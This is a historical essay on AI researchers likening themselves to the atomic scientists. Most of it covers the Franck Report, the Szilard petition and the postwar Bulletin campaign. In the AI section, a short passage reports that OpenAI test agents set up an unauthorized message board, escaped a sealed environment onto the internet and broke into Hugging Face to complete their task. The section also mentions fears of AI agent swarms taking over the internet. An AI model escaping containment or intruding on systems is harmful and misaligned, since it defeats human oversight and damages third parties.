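# AI Researchers Who Compare Themselves with the Atomic Scientists

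## The atomic scientists and the AI researchers who compare themselves with them

The atomic scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, the secret United States wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, and argued in private or in public over how governments should use and control the weapon. Since the 2010s, people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have compared themselves with these scientists, and journalists and academics have made the same comparison. Those who make it see both groups as specialists who understand a dangerous technology before everyone else and keep building it while warning the public about it.

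### From Szilard's idea to Nagasaki

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, later recalled that he was crossing a London street in 1933 when he realized how atomic energy might be released on a large scale. Neutrons, which are found in atomic nuclei, have no electric charge, so they can enter other nuclei without being repelled. If an element released two neutrons for every one it absorbed, a large enough mass of it would sustain a chain reaction, with each reaction setting off the next. UC San Diego's exhibit *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb*, which prints his recollection, places him near the corner of Southampton Row and High Holborn, though the exact spot is unknown.

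Richard Rhodes opens his history of the bomb with this scene, but Szilard did not invent the weapon on the curb. The historian Alex Wellerstein examined the patent that Szilard filed in 1934 and found that it described no bomb and barely a reactor. Szilard had no element that behaved as he needed, and he relied heavily on kinds of neutron that he only assumed existed. On The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Wellerstein credits him with having already thought through much of the rest when the missing process was discovered five years later.

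Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that process, fission, in Berlin in December 1938, when they found that neutrons broke uranium nuclei into two roughly equal pieces. Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled the Nazis to Sweden, worked out with her nephew Otto Frisch that each break released an enormous amount of energy for its size. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 1999), the Department of Energy's short history of the program, explains that physicists were alarmed because the breaking nucleus also releases neutrons, usually two, so a controlled chain of fissions could give steady heat and an unchecked one a huge explosion. The obstacle was obtaining uranium-235, the isotope that slow neutrons split. It makes up about one part in 140 of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the common uranium-238, so chemistry cannot separate them. With the magnetic method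 as it stood in 1940, a single machine would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram of uranium-235.

Szilard feared that German scientists would build an atomic bomb first. In July 1939 he and another Hungarian physicist, Eugene Wigner, visited Albert Einstein at a cabin on Long Island. They were worried that Germany might buy uranium mined in the Belgian Congo, and Einstein knew the Belgian queen. Einstein agreed to write to the Belgian ambassador instead and dictated a draft. Then Alexander Sachs, an economist and a friend of President Franklin Roosevelt, offered to take a letter to the White House, and Szilard reworked Einstein's draft for the president. This account comes from the Nuclear Museum's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017). Gosling says Einstein drafted the letter with Szilard's help. Not Even Past, a history site, says that many people contributed to the letter and that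 Szilard composed one version in his bathtub.

Einstein signed the version dated 2 August 1939. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) cited recent work by Szilard and Enrico Fermi and told the president that uranium might soon become an important source of energy and that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable. He urged the government to support the research, as he believed Germany was already doing. War broke out before Sachs could get an appointment, and he saw Roosevelt only on 11 October. According to the National Archives' *Found in the Archives* (2011), Roosevelt told his military adviser, "This requires action." The letter is the earliest of the atomic scientists' warning statements, meaning the letters, petitions and reports in which people who build a technology warn others about it, but it was also a request to start building.

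How much it achieved is debatable. The Nuclear Museum is certain it was vital. But the committee that Roosevelt set up began by recommending purchases of graphite and uranium oxide, and a British report did not conclude that a bomb was feasible until July 1941. Roosevelt approved production in January 1942. Wellerstein argues on The Nuclear Secrecy Blog that the United States had a bomb by 1945 because it moved from research to production. Several countries had research programs during the war, but only the United States went on to production.

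The Army took charge of construction in the summer of 1942, and in September Leslie Groves, soon a general, took command. Four sites carried the work:

- **Chicago.** The Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab, at the University of Chicago designed reactors and studied plutonium, a new element that reactors make from uranium and that also fissions. Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction there on 2 December 1942.
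- **Oak Ridge, Tennessee.** Vast plants separated uranium-235.
- **Hanford, Washington.** Reactors produced plutonium.
- **Los Alamos, New Mexico.** J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the bombs.

The project came to employ more than 130,000 people and cost nearly $2 billion, over nine-tenths of which went to factories and fissionable material. The scientists AI researchers now invoke were a small part of that workforce. The Met Lab, where most of the organized dissent arose, had about 2,000 staff in mid-1944.

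Fear of a German bomb had started the American project. By Gosling's account, an Allied intelligence mission found in 1944 that the fear was mistaken, and German scientists ended the war little nearer to a weapon than they had begun it. Germany surrendered on 7 May 1945, but the American work continued. That summer, Met Lab scientists, including Szilard, tried to prevent a surprise attack on Japan with a report and a petition. On 16 July the Los Alamos team exploded a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert in the Trinity test. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August, killing tens of thousands of people immediately. Japan surrendered on 14 August. Einstein had no part in the work because the authorities had refused him a security clearance over his pacifism. He said afterwards that he would have done nothing for the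 bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

### What the AI researchers build and what they fear

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Geoffrey Hinton, who spent about fifty years developing the approach they use, described training in a 2025 interview transcribed in The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025). A network of simulated brain cells makes a guess, such as the next word in a sentence, and a procedure then strengthens or weakens the connections between the cells to improve the next guess. Engineers write the procedure but not the behavior it produces, which is one reason they cannot fully predict what a new model will do.

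Hinton attributes most of the risks of AI, and all of the short-term ones, to people misusing it, for example to break into banks or design viruses. The other danger he describes is loss of control, in which AI systems become more capable than people and act against human interests, and nobody can stop them. Denver7's *AI industry leaders warn of existential threat* describes how this could happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps getting better at training itself until people can no longer oversee the process. Hinton often puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20% and admits that the figure is a gut feeling. He places himself between Yann LeCun, a fellow pioneer who expects people to stay in charge of machines they have built to obey, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who is sure that the machines would kill everyone.

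An incident in July 2026 illustrated the worry on a small scale. OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, inside a sealed computing environment. According to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorized, found a way onto the internet and broke into the company Hugging Face for information that would help them finish. The episode is good evidence that containment can fail, but weaker evidence that machines will form hostile aims of their own, because the agents were still working on the task OpenAI had set them.

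An AI scenario is a written story of how advanced AI might develop, offered as a forecast or planning aid. Unlike a bare statement of risk, it has a plot. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised the possibility that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Someone turning this into a scenario would have to describe how the swarm got loose, who noticed, and what the companies and governments did next.

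### Three claims under one analogy

Anyone who likens AI to the atomic bomb may be making any of three claims, and each rests on different facts.

Some people compare AI itself with the bomb. Elon Musk posted in 2014 that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. BigDATAwire's *AI Threat Like Nuclear Weapons, Hinton Says* (2023) cites a poll in which 36% of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with language, thought that human-level AI could cause a "nuclear-level catastrophe". These comparisons concern the size of a possible disaster and leave open whether AI spreads or does harm in a similar way to a weapon. Hinton fears AI, but he told his 2025 interviewer that the bomb was good for only one thing and that everyone could see how it worked, while AI will be useful in medicine, education and almost every industry. He concludes that nobody will stop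 developing it.

Some people compare frontier labs, as institutions, with the Manhattan Project. Rodrigo Córdova Rosado, a Harvard astronomer, told a panel audience that everyone he meets from the labs "talks like they're part of a Manhattan Project", according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. War on the Rocks quotes the congressional commission on economic and security relations with China, which in 2024 recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, implying that none existed yet. The same article notes that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone but faces voters and impeachment, whereas the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic decide on releases and answer to investors.

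This section is about the claim that AI researchers are like the atomic scientists in what they know and the choices they make. Michael Nielsen, who has worked on AI and, on matters unrelated to weapons, at Los Alamos, made the comparison directly in *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (2023), to an audience that included many AI workers. He described meeting a senior person at an AI startup who gave humanity about a 50% chance of extinction from AI and who, when Nielsen asked why they worked there, mentioned a nice house and car. Nielsen argued that people who build AI while deeply worried about it seem to be in a situation akin to that of the Manhattan Project's participants. His comparison does not cover the many AI workers who, he says, sincerely consider safety a minor problem.

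Writers who accept this claim draw opposite lessons from it. In *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, Posner (2026) writes that the scientists of the 1940s saw the dangers "almost from the outset" and felt impotent to limit them. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, published by Common Dreams, concludes from the same history that scientists have considerable influence, and with it a heavy responsibility. Posner's dating seems early. Szilard and his friends acted in 1939 because they feared a German bomb, and the first Met Lab paper on international control in Gosling's chronology dates from 1944, though scientists may have had private misgivings sooner.

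*Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, a newspaper column in Mint about OpenAI's chief executive, accepts one of the three claims and rejects the other two. It calls AI "equally world-changing", which grants the likeness to the bomb, at least in scale. It rejects the likeness between the institutions because the government started, ran and afterwards controlled the atomic program, while private companies started, funded and built AI with no comparable oversight. It also rejects the likeness between the people, arguing that Altman is a businessman, that no war presses the labs to hurry, and that "Dr. Frankenstein" fits AI's inventors better than Oppenheimer does. These positions are consistent, because a technology can matter as much as the bomb without coming from the same kind of program or the same kind of person. The column goes too far in saying that all of AI's inventors and leaders admit it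 may bring physical disaster, a claim that Hinton's account of LeCun refutes.

In 1942 Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether an atomic explosion could set the atmosphere alight, and found that it could not. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* accepts that AI is software, that it spreads through open publication and that private firms make it, but still holds up the physicists' discipline as a model for AI developers who talk of extinction. Bethe, however, had equations for his question. Hinton says that nobody knows how to calculate the probability that AI escapes control, so AI researchers could be as disciplined as the physicists and still be unable to settle the question.

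### The comparison by date

- **2014:** Musk's post on AI and nuclear weapons.
- **May 2023:** press coverage of Hinton's warnings, including, in BigDATAwire, his old habit of paraphrasing Oppenheimer about his own work.
- **July 2023:** Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer*, and with it the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" for a time when scientists face the consequences of what they are building.
- **30 August 2023:** Nielsen's talk before a private screening of the film.
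- **2024:** the congressional commission's call for a program on the Manhattan Project's model.
- **February 2025:** Energy Secretary Chris Wright's description of the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2".
- **7 August 2026:** Posner's article in *Forbes*.
- **September 2026:** Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the occasion for Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer "Destroyer of Worlds" Moment*; and, amid the same run of warnings, The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*.
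- **October 2026:** the Mint column against the comparison.

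## The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

In June and July 1945, scientists at the Met Lab wrote two warnings about using the atomic bomb against Japan. In the Franck Report, a secret sixteen-page paper dated 11 June, seven of them advised the government against an unannounced attack. In a petition to President Harry Truman dated 17 July, Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues asked him to hold the bomb back until Japan had heard the peace terms and refused them. Neither group ruled out every use of the bomb, though many later writers treat both documents as pleas never to drop it. The conditions each group attached show how far its position was from the government's.

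### Why the objections came from Chicago

The Met Lab's scientists had time to think because they had largely finished their main tasks, and according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011), they had more distance from the work than their colleagues at the other sites. Scientists at Los Alamos were racing to assemble the bombs. The physicist Nina Byers recounts in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (2002) that Richard Feynman, who worked there, admitted ruefully near the end of his life that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined. At the Met Lab in Chicago, younger scientists held seminars on the future of atomic energy even though the Army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes.

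Szilard had already tried to reach the White House. In March 1945 he wrote a memorandum warning that an enemy could smuggle atomic bombs into American cities in peacetime, and Einstein gave him a letter of introduction to Roosevelt. The president died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk. Truman's staff instead sent Szilard to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, and the two met in South Carolina on 28 May. Szilard's biographer says in *William Lanouette's Interview* (2014) that Byrnes favored using the bomb because Congress would want to know what the government had bought with two billion dollars, and because the weapon would make the Soviet Union easier to manage in eastern Europe.

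Szilard did not know that Byrnes also represented Truman on the Interim Committee. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had set up this group of senior officials in early May to recommend how to use atomic weapons, according to OSTI's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*. A Scientific Panel of four physicists advised it: Met Lab director Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer. On 1 June, at Byrnes's suggestion, the committee agreed that the United States should use the bomb on a Japanese war plant surrounded by workers' homes, as soon as possible and without warning.

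Compton briefed the Met Lab's staff the next day, which set off a flurry of activity, according to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. Accounts differ on how much he told them. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says he reported the committee's conclusions, while Byers thinks he left out the advice to use the bomb immediately. The Chicago scientists' own text fits Byers's account slightly better because they wrote as though the bomb's use were still undecided, but they may only have been tactful.

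### The argument of the Franck Report

James Franck, who chaired the Chicago committee, was a German refugee and a Nobel laureate in physics. The political scientist John Mark Hansen recalls in The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* that Franck had served in the First World War as an officer in the unit that introduced chlorine gas to the battlefield, and that he came to regret it deeply. The other members were Szilard, the physicists Donald Hughes and Joyce Stearns, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, the physician J. J. Nickson and the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch. Rabinowitch drafted the text and later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb in Japan.

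In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) claimed no authority on national policy. They wrote that they were speaking up because five years on the project had made them a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger that the rest of mankind did not. Earlier scientists, they argued, had usually been able to offer some defense against the weapons they invented, but they themselves could offer none against nuclear weapons, so protection would have to come from politics.

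The Franck Report first argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself. British scientists already knew as much as the Americans about the basic science, the French would catch up quickly, and Soviet physicists had understood the principles by 1940. When peace came, the project's staff would scatter to universities and continue related research. Secrecy might therefore protect the country for a few years at most. Monopolizing the world's uranium would work no better, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and very likely had large deposits.

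The Franck Report also argued that having more bombs than any other country would not make the United States safe. An attacker could hide bombs in American cities beforehand and explode them together, and a rival who feared being outnumbered might be more tempted to strike first. The report predicted that within ten years a bomb weighing less than a ton could destroy more than ten square miles of a city, and a nation with ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy 500 square miles or more. The country would then be safe only if no 500 square miles of it were worth attacking, which meant breaking up its big cities and dispersing their people and factories. The report acknowledged that the difficulties were staggering, and raised the idea to show what Americans would face without an international agreement.

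The Franck Report estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw even. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. It had help from spies inside the Manhattan Project, a possibility the report had not mentioned.

The Franck Report argued that if no monopoly could last, only an agreement could prevent an arms race. It held that every government, including the Soviet one, would want an agreement once it imagined losing its own cities, and that only a lack of trust stood in the way. The report therefore gave great weight to how the world first learned of the bomb. Dropping it on Japan without warning would shock the Soviet Union, America's allies and the neutral countries, and few would then trust American proposals to abolish a weapon that America had built in secret and used without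 notice. The report compared the bomb with poison gas, which the United States stockpiled but did not use, and which the public, according to polls, did not want used even to shorten the war.

The Franck Report weighed this loss of trust against a military gain it considered doubtful, because the first bombs would be small and inefficient and ordinary air raids would already have burned much of Tokyo, Nagoya, Osaka and Kobe. Japan surrendered eight days after the bombing of Hiroshima, but the Soviet Union had declared war on it in between, and historians still argue over how much the bombs contributed.

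The Franck Report therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations, then the name of the wartime alliance, in a desert or on a barren island. Afterward, America could tell the world that it had such a weapon, had not used it, and would give it up if other nations joined in supervising it. The report allowed that the United States might still use the bomb against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or to evacuate a certain region. Other nations would then share the responsibility.

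This advice assumed that an agreement was within reach. If it was not, the Franck Report argued, even a demonstration might be a mistake, because the arms race would begin no later than the next morning. America would do better to keep quiet and build up its lead until it could make explosives from thorium and common uranium, which the committee expected to yield a large stockpile in five or six years. But if Congress and the public would not pay for further work without seeing a result, secrecy might do more harm than good, since enough could leak out to start other countries working while America stood still.

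The Franck Report offered less on how control would work. An international board could ration uranium ore, which would be simple but would prevent nuclear power as well as bombs. It could instead allow unlimited production and track every pound mined, which would require more trust. The report also mentioned diluting the purified material with other isotopes so that nobody could quickly turn it into weapons. It said real inspection was essential under any method, because no country could stake its existence on other countries' signatures.

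### The reply from Washington

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, and Compton forwarded it to Stimson's office with a covering memo. In *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, the historian Peter Kirstein (2001) faults the memo for presenting the report as a call to outlaw the bomb in war and leaving out the conditions on which Franck and his colleagues would have accepted an attack. Compton also argued that delay would lengthen the war and lead to more deaths. Byers believes he meant to weaken the report's effect. She notes that he wrongly accused Franck and his colleagues of ignoring considerations they had discussed. They had explicitly weighed the saving of American lives.

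On 26 June Stimson's aide George Harrison described the report to him as opposing use of the bomb against any enemy country "at this time". Kirstein calls this inaccurate too, but it is fairer than Compton's summary. The authors had advised against an early attack under either of their assumptions about the future, and their conditions for a later one would have taken time to meet.

The Scientific Panel had already answered on 16 June in the two-page *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), which Oppenheimer signed for all four members. The panel reported that some of its colleagues wanted a purely technical demonstration, while others wanted immediate military use to save American lives. It was closer to the second group, writing that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and that it saw no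 acceptable alternative to direct military use.

The panel gave no reasons for thinking that a demonstration would fail. It asked whether a demonstration would end the war, while Franck and his colleagues wanted one mainly to preserve the trust on which international control depended, and doubted that even a bombed city would make Japan surrender. The panel did partly address the Chicago group's concern about trust by recommending that the United States tell Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it, and invite their suggestions on cooperation. At the Potsdam conference in July, Truman told Stalin only that America had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

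The four physicists gave an opinion on the political, social and military problems of atomic power, then ended by saying that they had no special competence in them. Franck's committee had made a similar disclaimer at the start of its report, so both sides claimed to know the facts better than other people but said they were not experts on what to do about them. The Interim Committee met again on 21 June and kept to its decision.

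### The petition and its two versions

The Franck Report argued mostly from national interest, and Kirstein calls its case for a demonstration tactical rather than ethical. But Alice Kimball Smith, whose *A Peril and a Hope* (1965) is the standard history of the atomic scientists' political work, wrote in an earlier article that the report's framers personally found the moral argument convincing and that Szilard wanted somebody to make it forcefully at the highest level. Her account appears in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, by Howard Gest, a microbiologist who signed a petition at Oak Ridge as a young chemist and later searched the National Archives to learn what had become of it.

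Szilard circulated his first draft on 3 July. In a covering letter to colleagues at other sites (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), he conceded that they had little chance of changing events but thought it important for scientists to go on record. He pointed out that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest against their government's crimes, though those Germans would have risked their lives, while the scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors.

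Objections to the wording led him to rewrite the text. The two versions are equally long, at eight paragraphs each, and share their opening almost word for word. The main changes come later:

| | Draft of 3 July | Version of 17 July |
|---|---|---|
| The bomb | Primarily a means for the "ruthless annihilation of cities" | A new means of destruction |
| American air raids on Japan | Likened to German raids on England that Americans had condemned | Not mentioned |
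| Postwar dangers | An era of devastation | The same, with added warnings about rival powers and an American duty of restraint |
| If Japan refuses published terms | America may need to re-examine its position | America might find itself forced to use the bomb |
| Closing request | No atomic bombs in the present phase of the war | No atomic bombs unless Japan has refused detailed, published terms |

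Compton later said that the first draft had called for outright rejection of the bomb and that opposition at the laboratory forced Szilard to retreat. Kirstein replies that both versions were conditional and differed mainly in tone. Each is partly right. In the body of the draft, Szilard (1945, *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*) allowed that the question might be re-examined if Japan refused published terms. But he left this condition out of the request itself and did not say what the re-examination should conclude. In the final version he moved the condition into the request and admitted that the answer might be an attack.

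In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, dated 17 July, Szilard (1945) and his co-signers asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs in the war unless it had published in detail the terms it would impose on Japan and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. If Japan did refuse, they asked that he himself decide whether to use the bombs, in light of the petition and all the other moral responsibilities involved.

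They did not ask for a demonstration or for a warning that named the bomb. Kirstein traces the belief that they did through several popular accounts, including a 1963 magazine article by Knebel and Bailey. *Secret Revealed After 18 Years* described Szilard as first demanding that the bomb not be used at all, then retreating to a demand for a warning. Szilard said in 1960 that a demonstration had not been the real issue. He thought it "just as immoral" to end a war by threatening violence as by using it, and argued that the United States could have negotiated.

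The government arguably met the petition's first request without having read the petition. On 26 July the Allies published the Potsdam Declaration, which set out terms, promised that disarmed Japanese soldiers could return home to peaceful lives, and threatened "prompt and utter destruction" without mentioning an atomic bomb. Japan's government did not accept the terms. Kirstein uses such points to argue that Szilard hardly departed from Truman's policy. But the petition called for terms "in detail", and the declaration did not say what would happen to the emperor, the detail that mattered most in Tokyo. Szilard had not listed the emperor among his terms either. Truman could not meet the second request because the petition never reached him.

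### Signatures, counterpetitions and Los Alamos

At Chicago, 59 people signed the petition's first draft and 70, including Szilard, signed the final version. The 70 ranged from Eugene Wigner to junior chemists, a technician and a woman whose job title was "computer", someone who did calculations by hand. Only two of the seven people who wrote the Franck Report, Szilard and Nickson, signed the final version.

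Published totals of petition signers across the Manhattan Project vary. Lanouette gives 155, which equals 70 from Chicago plus 85 from two petitions at Oak Ridge. Gest found about 152 in the archives, taking the Chicago total as 67, the number Szilard usually reported. Kirstein's figures add up to 157, apparently because they include two men who signed a counterpetition in favor of the bomb.

The petitioners at Oak Ridge wanted different things from those in Chicago. Eighteen scientists endorsed most of Szilard's first draft but replaced its ending with a call to warn Japan about the new weapon. Another 67, including Gest, asked the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb before using it "without restriction". The counterpetition came from George Parker, a chemist, and D. S. Ballantine, who accused Szilard of endangering the project's security and predicted that later generations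 would think less and less of the bomb. In a separate letter to Compton, Parker argued, much as Byrnes had to Szilard in May, that winning the war with the bomb would help to tame the Soviet Union.

Nobody at Los Alamos signed the petition. According to Lanouette, the Chicago physicist Ralph Lapp carried it there, and copies reached Edward Teller and others. Lanouette says Oppenheimer refused to let Teller circulate it, on the grounds that making policy was not the scientists' responsibility. Gest disputes the word "refused". He thinks Oppenheimer talked Teller out of it, and he cites the historian Martin Sherwin's suggestion that Teller had agreed with Oppenheimer all along, despite Teller's later regrets. Either way, Oppenheimer kept the petition from the scientists assembling the bomb, a month after he had signed the panel's advice to use it. He could have defended the difference by saying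 that the government had asked for the panel's opinion but not for the Los Alamos staff's.

### How the petition missed Truman

Szilard gave the petition to Compton on 19 July, with the signed copy in a sealed envelope for whoever was authorized to open the president's mail. Compton passed the papers to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy. Nichols sent them to Groves on 25 July and recommended forwarding them to Truman with suitable comments, partly to keep the scientists' political activity within official channels. That same day, the War Department ordered the first bomb to be dropped as soon as weather allowed after about 3 August.

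Groves held the papers for about a week and delivered them to Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was still abroad. Harrison filed them. Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, explained the decision in a 1946 memorandum, writing that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel. Compton and a colleague claimed in 1948 that the petition had gone to the White House, but Arneson's record contradicts them, as does the envelope, which Gest found in the War Department's secret file, torn open and with no mark of receipt.

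Groves's office had been working against Szilard for some time. According to Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest*, Groves wrote to Churchill's scientific adviser on 4 July, the date of Szilard's covering letter, to ask how to combat him, and FBI agents were already following Szilard.

### The Chicago poll

The Army also wanted to know how many scientists agreed with Szilard. At Compton's request Farrington Daniels, by then the Met Lab's director, polled 150 of them on 12 July, offering five procedures for using the new weapons:

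- **15 percent** chose to use them in whatever way was militarily most effective in bringing about a prompt surrender at the lowest cost to American forces.
- **46 percent** chose "a military demonstration in Japan", followed by a renewed opportunity to surrender before full use.
- **26 percent** chose an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, followed by the same opportunity.
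- **11 percent** chose a public experimental demonstration and no military use.
- **2 percent** chose to keep the weapons secret and not use them in the war.

Nichols added the first two figures and reported that 61 percent favored using the bomb in a military setting. In 1960, *U.S. News & World Report* added the second and third and found that 72 percent favored a demonstration and a chance to surrender before combat use. Lanouette added the second, third and fourth and found that 83 percent favored some kind of demonstration.

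All three sums are correct, and all depend on the 46 percent. People who chose that option may have pictured an explosion over empty land in Japan, a strike on an isolated military base, or a first attack on a city that would persuade Japan to surrender before more attacks followed. Kirstein notes that officials often used "military demonstration" as a euphemism for bombing everything in a target area. The phrase "before full use" also implies that the demonstration would itself be a limited use.

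Nichols reported to Groves that the scientists' papers and the poll generally supported "the present plans", although only 15 percent of those polled had clearly endorsed attacking without a further condition. His reading would treat Hiroshima as the demonstration, after which Japan had three days to surrender before the bombing of Nagasaki. Most of the scientists polled wanted to give Japan another chance to surrender before the full use of atomic weapons, but the poll doesn't show how many would have accepted Hiroshima as the demonstration.

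### What the documents changed before Hiroshima

The Franck Report drew a written reply from the Scientific Panel and led the Interim Committee to reconsider its recommendation briefly before reaffirming it. The Szilard petition prompted Nichols to collect opinions and Groves to delay the petition, but no official with power over the decision reconsidered anything because of it. Neither document changed the target, the date or the warning.

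Accounts differ on whether they could have done more. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Gest quotes with approval, holds that by 1945 the project had too much momentum for any petition to stop it. Lanouette likewise says that the bomb "had a life of its own" and that nobody truly debated its use. Byers thinks there was time to try a demonstration, because the invasion of Japan was not due until 1 November. She cites the official United States bombing survey, which concluded after the war that Japan would probably have surrendered by then without atomic bombs or an invasion. The surveyors had hindsight, however, and Byers herself doubts that Franck's group expected to succeed.

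Kirstein is right that none of the dissenters ruled out every use of the bomb. If their disagreements with the government were only modest, as he argues, they had little to change, and the question seems almost pointless. But his reading suits the petition better than the Franck Report, which would have required the government to reveal the bomb to its allies and the public and win their approval before attacking a city. The Interim Committee had decided to attack as soon as possible without warning. These policies were very different, even though both could have led to an atomic attack on Japan.

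Some of the evidence comes from dissenters with better access to political leaders. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged both Roosevelt and Churchill to share knowledge of the bomb with other nations, including the Soviet Union, and that September the two leaders signed a note rejecting the idea. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, dissented from its advice in writing and asked for a preliminary warning and a delay of only a few days. He obtained an interview with Truman, who assured him that he had carefully considered the question of invasion. Truman later told his aide Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and concluded that it would not be enough, though Clifford believed that nobody had ever given Truman the full argument for a demonstration.

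These cases suggest that better access to the president would not have been enough. Franck's committee treated Soviet trust as the most important thing at stake, while Byrnes hoped that the bomb would give America leverage over the Soviet Union. Warning him that the bomb would alarm the Soviets could not have settled that difference, because he already expected it to and counted that as an advantage. A military argument for a demonstration might have received more of a hearing. But Stimson believed that only a tremendous shock would make Japan's leaders surrender, and the government's own scientific advisers had told him they could think of no demonstration that would do it.

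Szilard's smaller aim, to put scientists on record, also met resistance. When Rabinowitch sought to publish the Franck Report in early 1946, Army censors required eight changes. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, compared the versions and found that several of the cuts were political and had no technical purpose. He later deciphered one heavily inked-out sentence, which expressed the fear that other nations would "regard us as a nascent Germany", though he is not certain of the word "nascent".

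After Nagasaki, Szilard tried to publish the petition, and Groves had it reclassified as secret. In a letter also stamped secret, an officer explained that readers might infer there had been dissension in the project. The Army also drew up lists that sorted the signers into "important" and "not important". Gene Dannen, who published the signers' names and job titles with the petition, infers that officials meant to use the lists for retaliation, but Kirstein found no evidence of a purge. The petition stayed classified until at least 1958.

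## The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and the campaign after the war

The bombing of Hiroshima made the Manhattan Project public, so scientists who had argued in secret memoranda could now make their case in newspapers. On 7 August 1945, the day after the attack, John Simpson, a young Chicago physicist, called a meeting of Manhattan Project scientists to discuss how to inform the public and policymakers, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the magazine that grew out of their efforts. Over the next year, Simpson and colleagues at the other sites built the scientists' movement, a public campaign for civilian and international control of atomic energy. The warnings of June and July had failed, but the campaign helped defeat a bill that the president had endorsed.

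### From memoranda to a magazine

Scientists at the Met Lab founded the Atomic Scientists of Chicago on 26 September 1945. Past and present scientific employees of the Manhattan Project could join if they had worked on some aspect of the bomb, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Atomic Scientists of Chicago records*. On 30 October members adopted a constitution that committed them to clarifying scientists' opinions and responsibilities concerning nuclear energy and to educating the public about the problems it raised. Members included James Franck, Leo Szilard, Glenn Seaborg and Farrington Daniels.

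Members did not have to agree about Hiroshima. UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained* says the Bulletin's founders helped build the bomb but protested using it against people. That fits Szilard better than it fits the movement as a whole. Garisto (2021), *December 1945*, a short history for the American Physical Society, says most atomic scientists initially supported the bombings, and quotes the historian Donald Strickland, who wrote that they reacted "first with elation and then with remorse". Even in the Met Lab's July poll, few scientists had picked an option that ruled out military use. Because people who had disagreed about Japan could still agree about what should happen next, the campaign attracted far more recruits than the petition had.

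The Bulletin began as the Chicago group's publication. Eugene Rabinowitch, the main author of the Franck Report, founded it with Simpson and another physicist, Hyman Goldsmith. The Nuclear Museum dates the founding to September, but that was when the association formed. The first issue is dated 10 December 1945, according to *Atomic Scientists of Chicago* in the archival directory SNAC. The early issues were mimeographed collections of articles. By then Rabinowitch and Simpson had already argued in *Life* magazine that scientists had a moral obligation to warn the public and policymakers about nuclear weapons. Rabinowitch edited the Bulletin until he died in 1973.

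Simpson believed that scientists were saying for the first time in modern history that they had to make judgments about the use of their inventions. Garisto traces this activism back to the 1930s. In 1938, after years of unemployment among scientists, some of them set up the American Association of Scientific Workers, which was close to a trade union. Its early members included J. Robert Oppenheimer. The association splintered when the Soviet Union signed its pact with Nazi Germany. The Army then accidentally helped scientists organize by gathering them at a few large sites, which gave those at each site colleagues to call at the others.

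### The fight over the May–Johnson bill

On 3 October 1945 President Truman urged Congress to pass the May–Johnson bill quickly. The Interim Committee, which had recommended attacking Japan without warning, had produced the draft, and the Army had helped write it, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The bill would have put all forms of atomic energy under a commission of military and civilian experts. Anyone who broke its secrecy rules could have faced ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine, about $150,000 in 2021 dollars.

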